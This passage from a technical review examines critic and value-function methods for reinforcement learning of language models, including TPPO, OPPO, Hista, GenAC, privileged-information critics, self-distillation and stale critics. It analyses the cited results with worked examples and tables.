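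Wang and colleagues offer another measure as evidence of better credit for steps. They compared the sign of each estimated advantage, R − V_φ(s), with the sign of a reference advantage that uses the sampled value instead. From the second checkpoint onwards, TPPO agreed with the reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO. But a critic that predicts something strictly between 0 and 1 always gives a positive advantage after success and a negative one after failure. The reference has the same sign unless all 128 continuations ended like the original answer, in which case it is exactly zero and the test counts a disagreement. The measure therefore mostly shows how often the outcome was still open. The share of intervals in which the sampled value changed at all fits this explanation:

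| Policy updates | TPPO's lead in advantage signs | TPPO's lead in intervals with any change in value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 15.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 19.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 500 | 19.4 points | 19.0 points |

The two columns are nearly the same, so the measure reflects a difference between the policies. By the last checkpoint, the sampled value changed in 68% of intervals for the policy trained with TPPO and in 49% for the one trained with PPO. The PPO policy's outcomes had become more predictable, and its next-token choices also lost variety faster. A policy can learn little from answers whose outcome is already fixed, so TPPO may have helped mainly by slowing this loss of variety.

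Some of TPPO's gain over PPO may also come from a weak PPO baseline. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, PPO training lowered the score of Qwen3.5-9B from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, TPPO beat PPO by 3.6 points but GRPO by less than one point. The loss function also matters. Switching PPO's critic to cross-entropy recovered part of the gain, while TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

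The best evidence that TPPO's step-level judgements are useful is that it did better than PPO in a run with lambda set to 0, where nearly all the credit came from predicted changes between segments. This is weak evidence if PPO's predicted changes are no better than chance. A steadier baseline and a more varied policy explain TPPO's overall gains better than precise credit for steps does.

### OPPO: Bayesian values without a critic

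*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same log-odds rule but trains no critic. It approximates the probability of a token given success by showing the policy the reference answer. The policy scores every token of a finished completion twice, with and without that answer in the prompt, and the algorithm adds the difference in log-probability to the running log-odds. The starting value is (k + 1)/(G + 2), where k is the number of successes in a group of G completions. The method needs one extra pass over each completion and no further sampling.

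The ratio in Bayes' rule should have the token's probability given failure in the denominator, but OPPO uses its ordinary probability. This biases the values even if showing the reference answer works perfectly. In the running example, the ratio for step A becomes 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 instead of 4, so the value is 0.62 instead of 0.8 after A, and 0.29 instead of 0.2 after B. In principle the approximation is unnecessary, because the first form of Bayes' rule above needs only the two probabilities OPPO already has, and it gives the correct value after A, 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The log-odds version has a practical advantage, though, because errors in the ratio can never push the value above 1.

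A more serious problem is that a token can fit the reference answer without helping the policy reach it, as when a wrong solution happens to mention the right number. To limit this problem, Li and colleagues take only the size of each token's advantage from the recursion. The sign depends on whether the completion scored above or below its group's average. When a completion chooses A and fails, A therefore gets a penalty, which is large because A changed the value so much. The average advantage can still have the right sign. If the size is the true advantage of 0.3, A gets +0.3 in 80% of cases and −0.3 in 20%, for an average of +0.18, and B averages −0.18.

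This correction turned out to be essential. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, OPPO scored 49.5% on the 2024 AIME and GRPO 46.4%, but without the correction OPPO fell to 43.0%. The running value is useful in a different way. For small changes, the advantage is approximately

A ≈ V(1 − V) log λ

where λ here stands for the evidence ratio, not the GAE setting. The factor V(1 − V) is largest at V = 0.5, so the method gives more weight to tokens written while the outcome is still open. Removing this factor lowered the AIME score to 46.8%, wiping out most of the gain over GRPO.

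Li and colleagues also report that their running values are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers with a predicted value of 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. Calibration is a weak test of how well a critic judges individual steps, because a critic can be perfectly calibrated by predicting the prompt's average success rate at every step.

### Numca and Hista: pooling similar partial answers

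Group methods already sample many completions of the same prompt, some of which pass through similar intermediate states. Chen and colleagues propose two ways to use this. One of them, Numca, is designed for maths and treats partial solutions as equivalent if they contain the same numbers. It estimates their value as the average final reward of all completions that reach those numbers. If step A in the running example writes down 12 and step B writes down 15, about 20 out of 40 completions will contain 12, and their average reward estimates step A's value of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.09.

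As a solution introduces more numbers, fewer other completions match it. Like the GRPO mean, the baseline average includes the completion's own return, which shrinks the advantage. If no other completion reaches the same set of numbers, the baseline equals the return and the advantage is zero, so Numca may give late, unusual steps no training signal.

Hista replaces matching numbers with similarity between the policy's internal activations. It compresses the activations of each partial answer into a short sequence of vectors, finds the most similar partial answers to the same prompt and averages their final rewards, giving closer ones more weight. Chen and colleagues prove that this average is no more biased than the group average, but they assume that partial answers with similar activations tend to end with the same reward. The proof also does not cover variance, which tends to increase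 when an estimate relies on only a few partial answers.

The benchmark supports the assumption. These are the mean absolute errors for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Estimate | Problems with many numbers | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, tested on its training data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
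| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two fresh continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three fresh continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Numca works where numbers mark progress and helps little elsewhere. Hista is about as accurate as two fresh continuations per prefix but needs no extra sampling. Each reference value is an average of 20 outcomes, so it is off by about 0.09 on average when the true value is 0.5. Even a perfect critic would show considerable error, which means Hista removes a larger share of the avoidable error than of the measured error.

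Adding Hista to existing group methods changed average benchmark scores modestly, by between −0.4 and +2.3 points depending on the model and method. It lowered the average for Qwen3-1.7B and in the one test with GSPO, a method that adjusts whole responses instead of tokens. Mean absolute error doesn't measure how well Hista ranks alternative next steps, so its lower error may not come from better judgement of individual steps.

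### Critics that reason before giving a value

*Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) proposes GenAC, a method whose critic reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons through them in a written assessment, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. The algorithm divides this number by 10. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate.

The case for this design comes partly from complexity theory. An ordinary critic predicts a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Some decision problems have value functions that such a network almost certainly cannot compute, however large it is, but that a network can compute if it first writes out intermediate steps. The theory does not establish that the values of partial maths solutions are this hard to compute.

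GenAC's critic first imitates assessments written by GPT-5 and then trains with reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 − (R − v̂)², where R is the observed return and v̂ is the critic's estimate. The expected reward is highest when v̂ = V(s), so the critic has the same target as an ordinary one trained with squared error. Rounding v̂ to tenths adds an error of at most 0.05.

The researchers tested the critic on partial solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base. Before training, its mean squared error was 0.299, worse than always predicting 0.5, which gives an error of at most 0.25. Imitating GPT-5 lowered the error to 0.137, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.051. GPT-5's own error was 0.129, higher than the critic's after reinforcement learning. GPT-5 may be much better than the small model at judging whether a solution is correct, but the value of a partial solution depends on what Qwen3-8B-Base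 will do next.

Reasoning also helped the critic rank alternative next segments of an answer:

| Number of alternatives | Chance | Ordinary critic finds the best | GenAC's critic finds the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic is clearly above chance here, unlike the PPO critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested. Part of the difference may be that the ordinary critic was trained to convergence on a fixed policy, while the PPO critic was trained as its policy kept changing. The two studies also used different models and split answers into steps differently.

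In one example, the policy wrongly rejected a valid solution to a problem about parallel tangents. GenAC's critic identified the mistake and lowered its prediction from 0.6 to 0.1, while the ordinary critic gave misleading values. On the prompts it was trained for, GenAC's squared error was only 20% lower than the ordinary critic's (0.0531 against 0.0666), so the difference between the critics is clearer in the ranking test than in the average error.

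Better ranking brought only a small improvement in the policy. GenAC averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO, and each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. TPPO improved sign accuracy by much less, but its policy gain was several times larger. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they give little reason to expect that any one of these measures of a critic will predict how much the policy improves.

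## Giving the critic information the policy does not have

Developers discard the critic after training, so its inputs can include information that the policy will never receive, such as the correct answer, a worked solution, or other completions of the same prompt with their returns. Researchers call this privileged information. It makes the critic's task much easier, because a critic without the answer must more or less solve the problem itself to evaluate a half-finished solution.

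The idea is older than language models. Robotics researchers trained policies that saw only camera images, using critics that saw the full state of the simulator. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points to programs that play the video game StarCraft II, whose critics saw parts of the game hidden from the policy.

### What the critic may see

Let z be the extra information. If the critic serves only as a baseline, the policy update multiplies ∇log π(a | s) by R − V(s, z). For a given prefix s and information z, the baseline's average contribution is

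V(s, z) Σ_a P(a | s, z) ∇log π(a | s)

If z is independent of the next token given the prefix, then P(a | s, z) = π(a | s). The sum is then zero for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline, so the update stays unbiased.

A reference answer meets this condition because it existed before the policy wrote anything. Other completions of the same prompt and their returns also meet it, because the policy sampled them separately. The condition rules out the later tokens of the completion being evaluated, its return, and any feedback on it, such as a compiler error message.

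A critic that is given the completion's own return R will learn to output it. Its prediction is then R at every token, so its training loss is zero, but every advantage is R − R = 0 and the policy learns nothing.

Leaking the next token to the critic causes the same problem, even if the critic is never given the return. Suppose that in the running example the critic receives, at the prompt, the step that the completion takes next. A well-trained critic then predicts 0.8 before A and 0.2 before B. Returns after A also average 0.8, so A's advantage averages zero, and so does B's. The average gradient for the first step is therefore zero instead of 0.15, and the policy never learns to prefer A.

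Manvi and colleagues tested the forbidden case by training three critics on the same targets with different extra information. They then compared each critic's predictions on new completions with those of their best critic, token by token:

| Extra information | Training loss | Correlation on new completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.569 |
| Correct answer | 0.075 | 0.704 |
| The completion itself and its return | 0.000 | 0.000 |

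The last row fits the theory, since a prediction that never changes within a completion cannot follow the value as it rises and falls. One puzzling detail is that the paper describes the targets as another critic's predictions, which a critic that only repeats a return of 0 or 1 should not match exactly. The argument for the ban doesn't depend on this experiment.

A completion's return can also reach the critic through its parameters, if the critic trains on a batch before scoring it. Venkatraman and colleagues avoid this by scoring every completion first and only then adding it to the critic's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, deliberately do the opposite, so that the critic has caught up with the latest policy when it makes its predictions. If this moves every prediction by the same fraction η towards the completion's own return, the advantage becomes

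R − V − η(R − V) = (1 − η)(R − V)

which only makes the update smaller. An uneven shift could bias it. In their ablation, dropping the early update lowered average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 56.3% to 55.0%, so a more current critic seems to have been worth more than the strict guarantee.

A critic that sees the reference answer still needs to see the prefix as well. According to *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), the original method in robotics gave the critic the hidden state but not the history that the policy had seen, which biased its estimate of the value that the policy gradient requires. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) identified this bias and proposed an unbiased alternative. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extended the result to other kinds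 of extra signal.

### Why the information helps

Extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse, but it does not improve it in the cases that matter here. Qi and colleagues point out that the prompt already determines the reference answer, so showing the critic the answer leaves the ideal value unchanged. Showing it other completions from the same policy also leaves the ideal value unchanged, because they are independent draws. The value after step A is 0.8 whether the others succeeded or failed.

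The extra information helps in practice because a real critic does not have the answer to every problem or an exact measure of how good the policy is at each one. Suppose the critic is given 31 other completions in the running example. About 15 of them choose step A, and about 12 of those succeed. A critic that can recognise step A could then estimate its value with a standard error of about 0.10, even if it can't do any of the mathematics.

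*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the randomness of the outcome sets a minimum error for a critic that sees no other completions, and that seeing them can lower this minimum. The paper's inequality is correct, but it allows the two minimums to be equal, and they are equal when the completions are drawn independently from a fixed policy. A sufficiently capable critic would therefore not need the other completions, and the experiments show only that current critics do.

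### Le Critique: a better-informed baseline

*Le Critique*, which Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI published in August 2026, tested informed critics purely as baselines. With lambda at 1, the extra information could help the policy only by reducing noise. All the runs trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Task | Completions per prompt | What the informed critic saw |
|---|---|---|
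| Reasoning Gym puzzles | 1 or 8 | The correct answer |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's output or a suitable input | 4 | The other three completions and their returns |
| Sudoku, filling in one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid |

The experiments compared a group mean, a plain critic and an informed critic, except with one completion per prompt, where a group mean can't be used. The informed critic earned the highest reward in all four settings. On Reasoning Gym, the plain critic also beat the group mean, and with eight completions per prompt the informed critic was only slightly better than the plain one. On CodeIO, the plain critic did slightly worse than the group mean, while the informed critic did better. This is encouraging for tasks without a reference answer, because the informed critic's extra information came from completions the policy had already written.

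The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the plain critic did clearly worse than the group mean. To judge a half-filled grid, a critic has to know whether the grid can still be completed correctly. The plain critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to find out, but the informed critic only has to compare the grid with the solution. Sudoku attempts were also the longest, at up to 32,768 tokens.

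The informed critic explained more of the variance in returns in every setting, which directly reduces the noise in the advantages when lambda is 1. Explained variance improved least on Reasoning Gym with eight completions and most on Sudoku, which also had the smallest and largest gains in reward, respectively. Noise reduction should produce this pattern, but four settings are too few to establish a general rule.

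The comparison between the two critics is fair because they used the same settings and hardware. The comparison with the group mean favours the critics, which had two extra machines with eight GPUs each, doubling the hardware on Reasoning Gym. The scores are training rewards averaged over two or three runs, so they do not show how well the policies would do on a separate test.

### TETHER: mixing the critic with the group mean

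A critic is least reliable early in training, when it has seen little data. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore propose TETHER, a baseline that starts as the group baseline and moves towards the critic as the critic improves:

b_mix = (1 − ρ) b + ρV

Here b is the average return of the other completions in the group, V is a plain critic's prediction at the current token, and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. After each batch, the algorithm finds the weight that would have predicted the returns with the smallest squared error. This has a simple solution, cut off at 0 and 1:

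ρ = E[ (R − b)(V − b) ] / E[ (V − b)² ]

An exact critic would get a weight of 1, but a critic with no information about individual prompts can also get some weight. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, and the critic always predicts 0.5. With groups of four, the best weight for the critic is 0.03/0.19, or about 0.16, because moving a noisy group average slightly towards 0.5 makes it more accurate.

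The weight for a batch must come from earlier batches. If the algorithm fitted it on the same batch, the baseline would depend on that batch's returns and bias the gradient. For example, suppose the algorithm fits the weight to a single completion at the prompt of the running example, where the critic predicts 0.5 and the other completions average 1/3. If the completion succeeds, the best-fitting weight is 1, which gives an advantage of 1/2. If it fails, the best-fitting weight is 0, which gives −1/3. Averaged over all outcomes, the gradient for the first step falls from 0.15 to 0.125. In a large batch, each completion has little influence on the weight and the bias is tiny, but using an older weight removes it without any drawback.

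The best weight for one batch is noisy, so TETHER keeps a running average that moves 5% of the way towards the new estimate after each batch. Training starts with ρ = 0.

TETHER beat the plain critic on all four tasks tested, which were the three earlier ones and formal proofs in Lean. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and the proofs, matched it on CodeIO and fell short of it on Sudoku. The critic's weight became largest on Sudoku, although the plain critic had done worst there on its own. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that a poor critic holds back the policy at the start and that the policy never catches up. Giving the critic the solved grid worked better than mixing on this task, since the informed critic beat the group mean and TETHER did not.

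### In-Context Value Learning

In-Context Value Learning, a method by Manvi and colleagues, gives the critic much more information. To estimate the value of a partial answer, the critic uses up to 31 other completions of the same problem, each marked with its return. The average of those returns gives a good estimate of the value at the prompt, and the marked answers help the critic determine whether a finished solution is right. For the stages in between, the critic has to compare the partial answer with similar passages in the other completions.

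They had Qwen3-1.7B write 32 completions of up to 32,000 tokens for each problem in three maths collections, and trained a critic based on the same model to predict the outcomes. Its training loss was lower than that of a critic that saw only the correct answer, and was still lower at the end of training. Its accuracy also kept improving with more completions in its context.

To test predictions within an answer, they took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 completions and estimated the true value at each point from eight continuations. These are the average squared errors:

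| Part of the answer | Plain critic | Critic with other completions |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The errors fell by more than half in every part. However, the plain critic was a weak baseline, since it did worse than a constant guess of 0.5 in the middle of an answer. The sample is also small. Using eight continuations adds an error of up to 0.03 by itself, so the informed critic's late predictions may be almost as good as this test can measure.

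For the policy experiment, they collected 1,024 new completions, one for each of 1,024 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The critic stayed fixed and scored these completions once. PPO then trained the policy on the stored values:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.5% | 72.4% | 45.6% | 80.9% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% | 58.1% | 85.0% |
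| Plain critic, lambda = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% | 55.1% | 83.8% |
| Plain critic, lambda = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% | 47.8% | 80.4% |
| In-context critic, lambda = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% | 57.4% | 83.5% |
| In-context critic, lambda = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% | 70.3% | 86.9% |

At lambda = 0, where all the credit comes from changes in the critic's prediction, the plain critic was almost useless as a training signal, while the in-context critic gave the best result on every benchmark. Both critics were trained on the same offline data, so the extra completions in the context probably explain the difference.

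The comparison with GRPO is less even, because the critic had learned from 32 completions for each of tens of thousands of problems, whereas GRPO had only the 1,024 new completions. The older completions came from the same starting model, so GRPO could have trained on many of them too. The result shows that a critic can transfer what it learned from a large dataset to the policy through a few new completions, but not that this is the best use of the dataset.

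Manvi and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They tested one model with 1.7 billion parameters, only on maths with right-or-wrong rewards, and the critic was not tested on a policy that changed over many rounds of training. The long context also takes a lot of memory.

### Which information is most useful

Liang and colleagues tested a similar idea in ordinary online training, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The policy writes eight completions per problem. For each one, the critic reads one correct and one incorrect completion from the other seven, labelled as such. If the others all had the same outcome, the critic reads two of them, and if they all failed, it also gets the correct answer. Lambda is 1. These are average accuracies on five sets of competition problems:

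| What the critic sees besides the partial answer | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| The correct final answer | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Two completions with the same outcome, labelled | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| One correct and one incorrect completion, unlabelled | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| One correct and one incorrect completion, labelled | 50.3% | 51.6% |

The best group method, DAPO, reached 46.2% and 49.3%. A pair with one success and one failure doesn't indicate how often the policy solves the problem, so the gain cannot come mainly from information about difficulty. The contrast between the two completions seems to matter more. In Liang and colleagues' example, the completions match until one expands a square incorrectly, which isolates the error for the critic.

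They also compared both critics' predictions with the results of 256 continuations per prefix. The plain critic's error mostly grew as the answer went on, and near the end its mean squared error was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the informed critic. By that point the outcome is nearly settled, so the plain critic often could not tell whether an almost finished solution was right.

Wu and colleagues gave their critic the dataset's worked solution, which made its predictions worse early in the answer and better late in it. This makes sense, because a solution helps the critic check the work but doesn't show how often the policy succeeds. Other completions provide both kinds of information, and when Manvi and colleagues gave them to their critic, its predictions improved in every part of the answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, full solutions still helped more than final answers alone,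 with an average of 56.3% against 54.6% on four maths benchmarks.

More accurate predictions from the critic do not guarantee a better policy. Qi and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems. Rewards rose faster and explained variance was higher, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked sooner and then declined, because the policy overfitted the small dataset earlier. With about 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answer improved training speed and AIME accuracy. Giving it official solutions helped modestly, although only 7,300 of the problems had one. In another experiment, a language model graded open-ended answers using a written rubric. Showing the critic the rubric raised explained variance but did not improve the policy.

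### Should the critic reduce noise or assign credit?

*Le Critique* and In-Context Value Learning agree on what information a critic may see but disagree on how to use the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues use it to reduce noise, while the real outcome still determines the credit. They warn that lowering lambda introduces bias, although their small test favoured a value just below 1. Manvi and colleagues let the critic assign the credit. In the running example, an exact critic with lambda at 0 gives step A +0.3 even when the completion later fails, and the tokens that caused the failure share −0.8. With lambda at 1, step A gets −0.5 in that completion.

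The independence condition is enough only for the first use, because it does not remove the bias from bootstrapping when the critic is wrong. Choosing lambda = 0 therefore relies on the critic being accurate, and the evidence on whether this works well is mixed.

Manvi and colleagues' results are the best argument for this approach, but their explanation is doubtful. They say that their critic brought little benefit at lambda = 0.99 because that setting relies on observed returns. On answers of thousands of tokens, however, both of their settings rely almost entirely on the critic for early tokens. The settings differ in how widely they spread credit. Lambda = 0 credits a token with the next change in the critic's prediction, whereas 0.99 adds up the changes over roughly the next 100 tokens. If the changes are uncorrelated and equally large, this gives the advantage about 50 times the variance.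 The experiment therefore suggests that concentrating credit worked better than spreading it. It did not include lambda = 1, so it cannot show that using the critic's predictions works better than using the real outcome.

Wen and colleagues also rely on the critic with lambda at 0, but over much larger pieces of text. Their policy continues a stored partial proof by up to 10,000 tokens before the critic scores it. The critic also receives a correct solution from an earlier attempt when one is available, which lowered its error at all four checkpoints they tested. They trust the critic on a problem only if its recent average error is low, its last error on that problem was lower still, and the policy has solved the problem at least once.

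With this method, the policy's score on olympiad proofs peaked at 20.6%, about two points above GRPO's best. Cutting the chunks to 2,000 tokens lowered the peak to 16.6%, and the score later fell to 13.6%. Wen and colleagues suggest that longer chunks are easier to judge. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Manvi and colleagues' experiment, in which assigning credit to single tokens worked. Their critic was trained on a large dataset and kept fixed, while Wen and colleagues' critic learned alongside a changing policy and partly from its own predictions, which may explain the difference.

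Liang and colleagues also found that, from one reasoning step to the next, changes in their informed critic's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with changes in the measured value. The plain critic's correlation was close to zero, so the information helped, but a signal this weak seems better suited to a baseline than to replacing the outcome. Using an informed critic as a baseline is the safer choice until somebody repeats the lambda = 0 experiment over many rounds of training.

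### Giving the information to a teacher instead

On-policy self-distillation gives the extra information to a copy of the policy instead of a critic. The copy, called the teacher, reads the reference solution and then computes its own next-token probabilities at every point of a completion that the ordinary policy wrote. Training moves the policy towards the teacher by minimising

Σ_t D( π(· | s_t, z) ‖ π(· | s_t) )

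where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Every token gets a detailed training signal, with no critic and no need to wait for a reward.

A token can be a good choice for a model that has the reference solution but a bad one for the policy, which doesn't. Suppose the reference solution in the running example uses step B, a short argument that the policy gets wrong four times out of five. The teacher, which is given the solution, will favour B and train the policy to choose it. An informed critic given the same solution still learns a value of 0.2 for B, because it is trained on the results of the policy's own attempts.

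Self-distillation therefore changes the goal of training, whereas an informed baseline does not. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes the problem as leakage of the reference answer through the teacher, and weakens the teacher's influence most at the tokens that contribute most to the leakage. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites an experiment in which the extra information lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. The review concludes that information is riskier the more of the solution it reveals.

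Direct comparisons with self-distillation mostly favour the critic. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation lowered a Qwen3 model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 49.8% to 34.8%, while PPO raised it to 50.6%. Liang and colleagues tried several configurations and saw training collapse with two self-distillation methods. A third, which combines the teacher with rewards, reached 41.4% with the 4B model, compared with 50.3% for their informed critic. In Manvi and colleagues' short experiment, self-distillation raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 9.5% to 20.0%, slightly above GRPO, but it scored below GRPO on the other three benchmarks and well below their critic on all four. All three groups were testing self-distillation as a rival to their own method, so they may not have found its best settings.

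Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving the same solution to a critic and a teacher. The critic and the real outcome determine each token's advantage, and the teacher can only raise or lower some of the positive advantages by up to 20%. On four maths benchmarks, the informed critic alone raised PPO's average from 53.5% to 55.7%, and adding the teacher raised it to 56.3%. On logic puzzles, the teacher contributed more than the critic, although the total gain was only 1.6 points.

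In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the informed teacher writes the completions itself. It learns to earn high rewards while staying close to the ordinary policy, which learns from those completions at the same time. This could help on problems that the policy never solves alone, where an informed critic cannot do much because it has no successes to learn from.

A teacher can also use feedback on the completion it is judging, such as a failed test or a written critique. The independence condition rules this out for a critic, even though such feedback may be the most specific information available about what went wrong.

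## Value functions for a policy that keeps changing

The value of a prefix depends on how the policy would finish the answer, so training changes the very numbers the critic is trying to learn. Suppose that in the running example training raises the probability of step A from 0.5 to 0.9. The value of the prompt becomes

V(x) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The stored targets for the prompt still average 0.5, so they are out of date. The advantages also change, from +0.3 to +0.06 for A and from −0.3 to −0.54 for B, because A is now the policy's usual choice. The values after A and B stay at 0.8 and 0.2 only if the policy finishes its answers as before. In a real model, the same parameters produce every token, so those values usually change too.

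*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same prefix has different values for two models. The problem is to find the smallest distance from 1 + i to any complex number z for which z − 4/z is purely imaginary. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion both work out that z lies on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then uses the fact that 1 + i is inside the circle to get the right distance, 2 − √2. The smaller one switches to trigonometry and makes mistakes. The paper puts the value of the shared text near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller. One solution from each model can't establish those values, but a critic that reads only the text would assign both models the same value, so it cannot be right about both.

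### What a stale critic does to the update

The harm depends on lambda. With lambda at 1 the critic is only a baseline, so predicting 0.5 instead of 0.74 leaves the average update unchanged. It raises the mean squared advantage from 0.19 to 0.25, which usually means a noisier gradient. (In this example the gradient's variance is actually lower with the stale baseline, 0.020 against 0.035. The rare step B has by far the largest effect on θ and usually fails, which favours a low baseline.)

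With lambda at 0, a stale critic can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy still chooses A and B equally often but has learned to carry out step B properly, which raises the value after B from 0.2 to 0.9. The average gradient for the first step should now be −0.025, slightly in favour of B. A critic that still predicts 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B gives +0.15 instead, which moves the policy towards A even though A is now the worse step. Observed returns would reflect the change at once, because completions that choose B now succeed nine times out of ten.

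Developers can keep training the critic alongside the policy, freeze a critic trained in advance, or tell the critic which policy it is judging.

### Retraining the critic alongside the policy

PPO retrains its critic on every new batch, and some evidence suggests that continual retraining lets a value estimator track a changing policy. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes an estimator that predicts the return from the policy's internal states. Every 40 steps, the researchers sampled eight completions for each validation prompt and compared the average reward with the prediction. The error stayed stable throughout training. They attribute this stability to the continual updates, but the estimator's input also changes with the policy, which may help.

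Zhang and colleagues found that a retrained critic can fail on new prompts. They fine-tuned a critic for five passes at each checkpoint of a GRPO run and measured its AUC, which is how often the critic gave a higher prediction to a prompt the policy usually solved than to one the policy usually failed. Guessing scores 0.5. Across three policies, the critic scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on prompts that could also appear in its earlier training data, but only 0.51 to 0.56 on prompts it had never seen. It had apparently memorised which prompts were hard. Five passes per checkpoint encourage memorisation, so critics that see each batch only once or twice may do better.

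### One completion per prompt

It is harder for a value function to keep up with the policy in agent training, because some attempts take far longer than others. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating while slow attempts continue, so each finished attempt was written by one or more older versions of the policy. Group methods add to the delay because they wait for the slowest completion.

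*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method that samples one completion per prompt instead of a group, trains on it as soon as it finishes and replaces the group baseline with a critic. SAO was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update. The targets still come from slightly older policies, so the extra update can reduce the lag but not remove it. Hou and colleagues also froze the critic's attention layers, because those layers had made its training unstable. They skipped tool outputs when computing one-step errors, because the policy did not write that text. The critic learns from observed returns, while the policy's lambda is 1 − 1/(1.5l) for an answer of l tokens. This rule has the same form as VAPO's, but at the first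 token it leaves about half of the weight (e^(−2/3) ≈ 0.51) on the real outcome, which limits the damage from a lagging critic.

They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to solve maths problems with the help of Python:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Critic with no frozen layers | 90.6% | 74.5% |
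| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| GRPO with SAO's limits on old tokens | 93.5% | 70.8% |

Using a running average of past rewards as the baseline left the policy's performance roughly unchanged. If training visits each prompt once per pass through the data, a prompt's last eight rewards span eight passes, so this baseline is very stale. SAO's lead over GRPO is harder to interpret, because it could come from the variety of prompts as well as from the critic. Both methods used 128 completions per batch, but SAO spread them over 128 prompts and GRPO over 16. SAO also had to train a second network.

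Another experiment changed the reward instead, with a language model judge rewarding three writing styles in turn. SAO recovered faster after each switch than a version whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards. Hou and colleagues attribute the slower recovery to old rewards left in that average. If the batches held 128 completions, as in the main experiments, one batch would replace all the old rewards, so they can explain only a short delay. The critic's ability to distinguish one prompt or answer from another may matter more.

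One completion per prompt can also work without a critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the average reward of the current batch from each completion's reward. They compared 128 prompts with one completion each to 32 prompts with four each, keeping the other settings the same. The two versions learned at a similar rate for about 4,000 updates, and their AIME accuracy differed by less than half a point on average.

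The training problems suited this baseline because the starting model solved each of them between 20% and 80% of the time. If success rates are spread evenly over that range, the batch average estimates a prompt's value with a mean squared error of about 0.03, compared with 0.073 for the average of the other three completions in a group of four. If rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the errors are about 0.083 and 0.056, so the group average is more accurate. A critic should therefore be most useful when prompts differ widely in difficulty.

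### Correcting for old completions

Importance sampling reweights old completions by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. In the running example, completions from the old policy get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if they chose A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if they chose B. The weighted average return is then

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74

which is the new value of the prompt. For a long answer, the correct weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, and this quickly gets out of hand. A ratio of just 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000.

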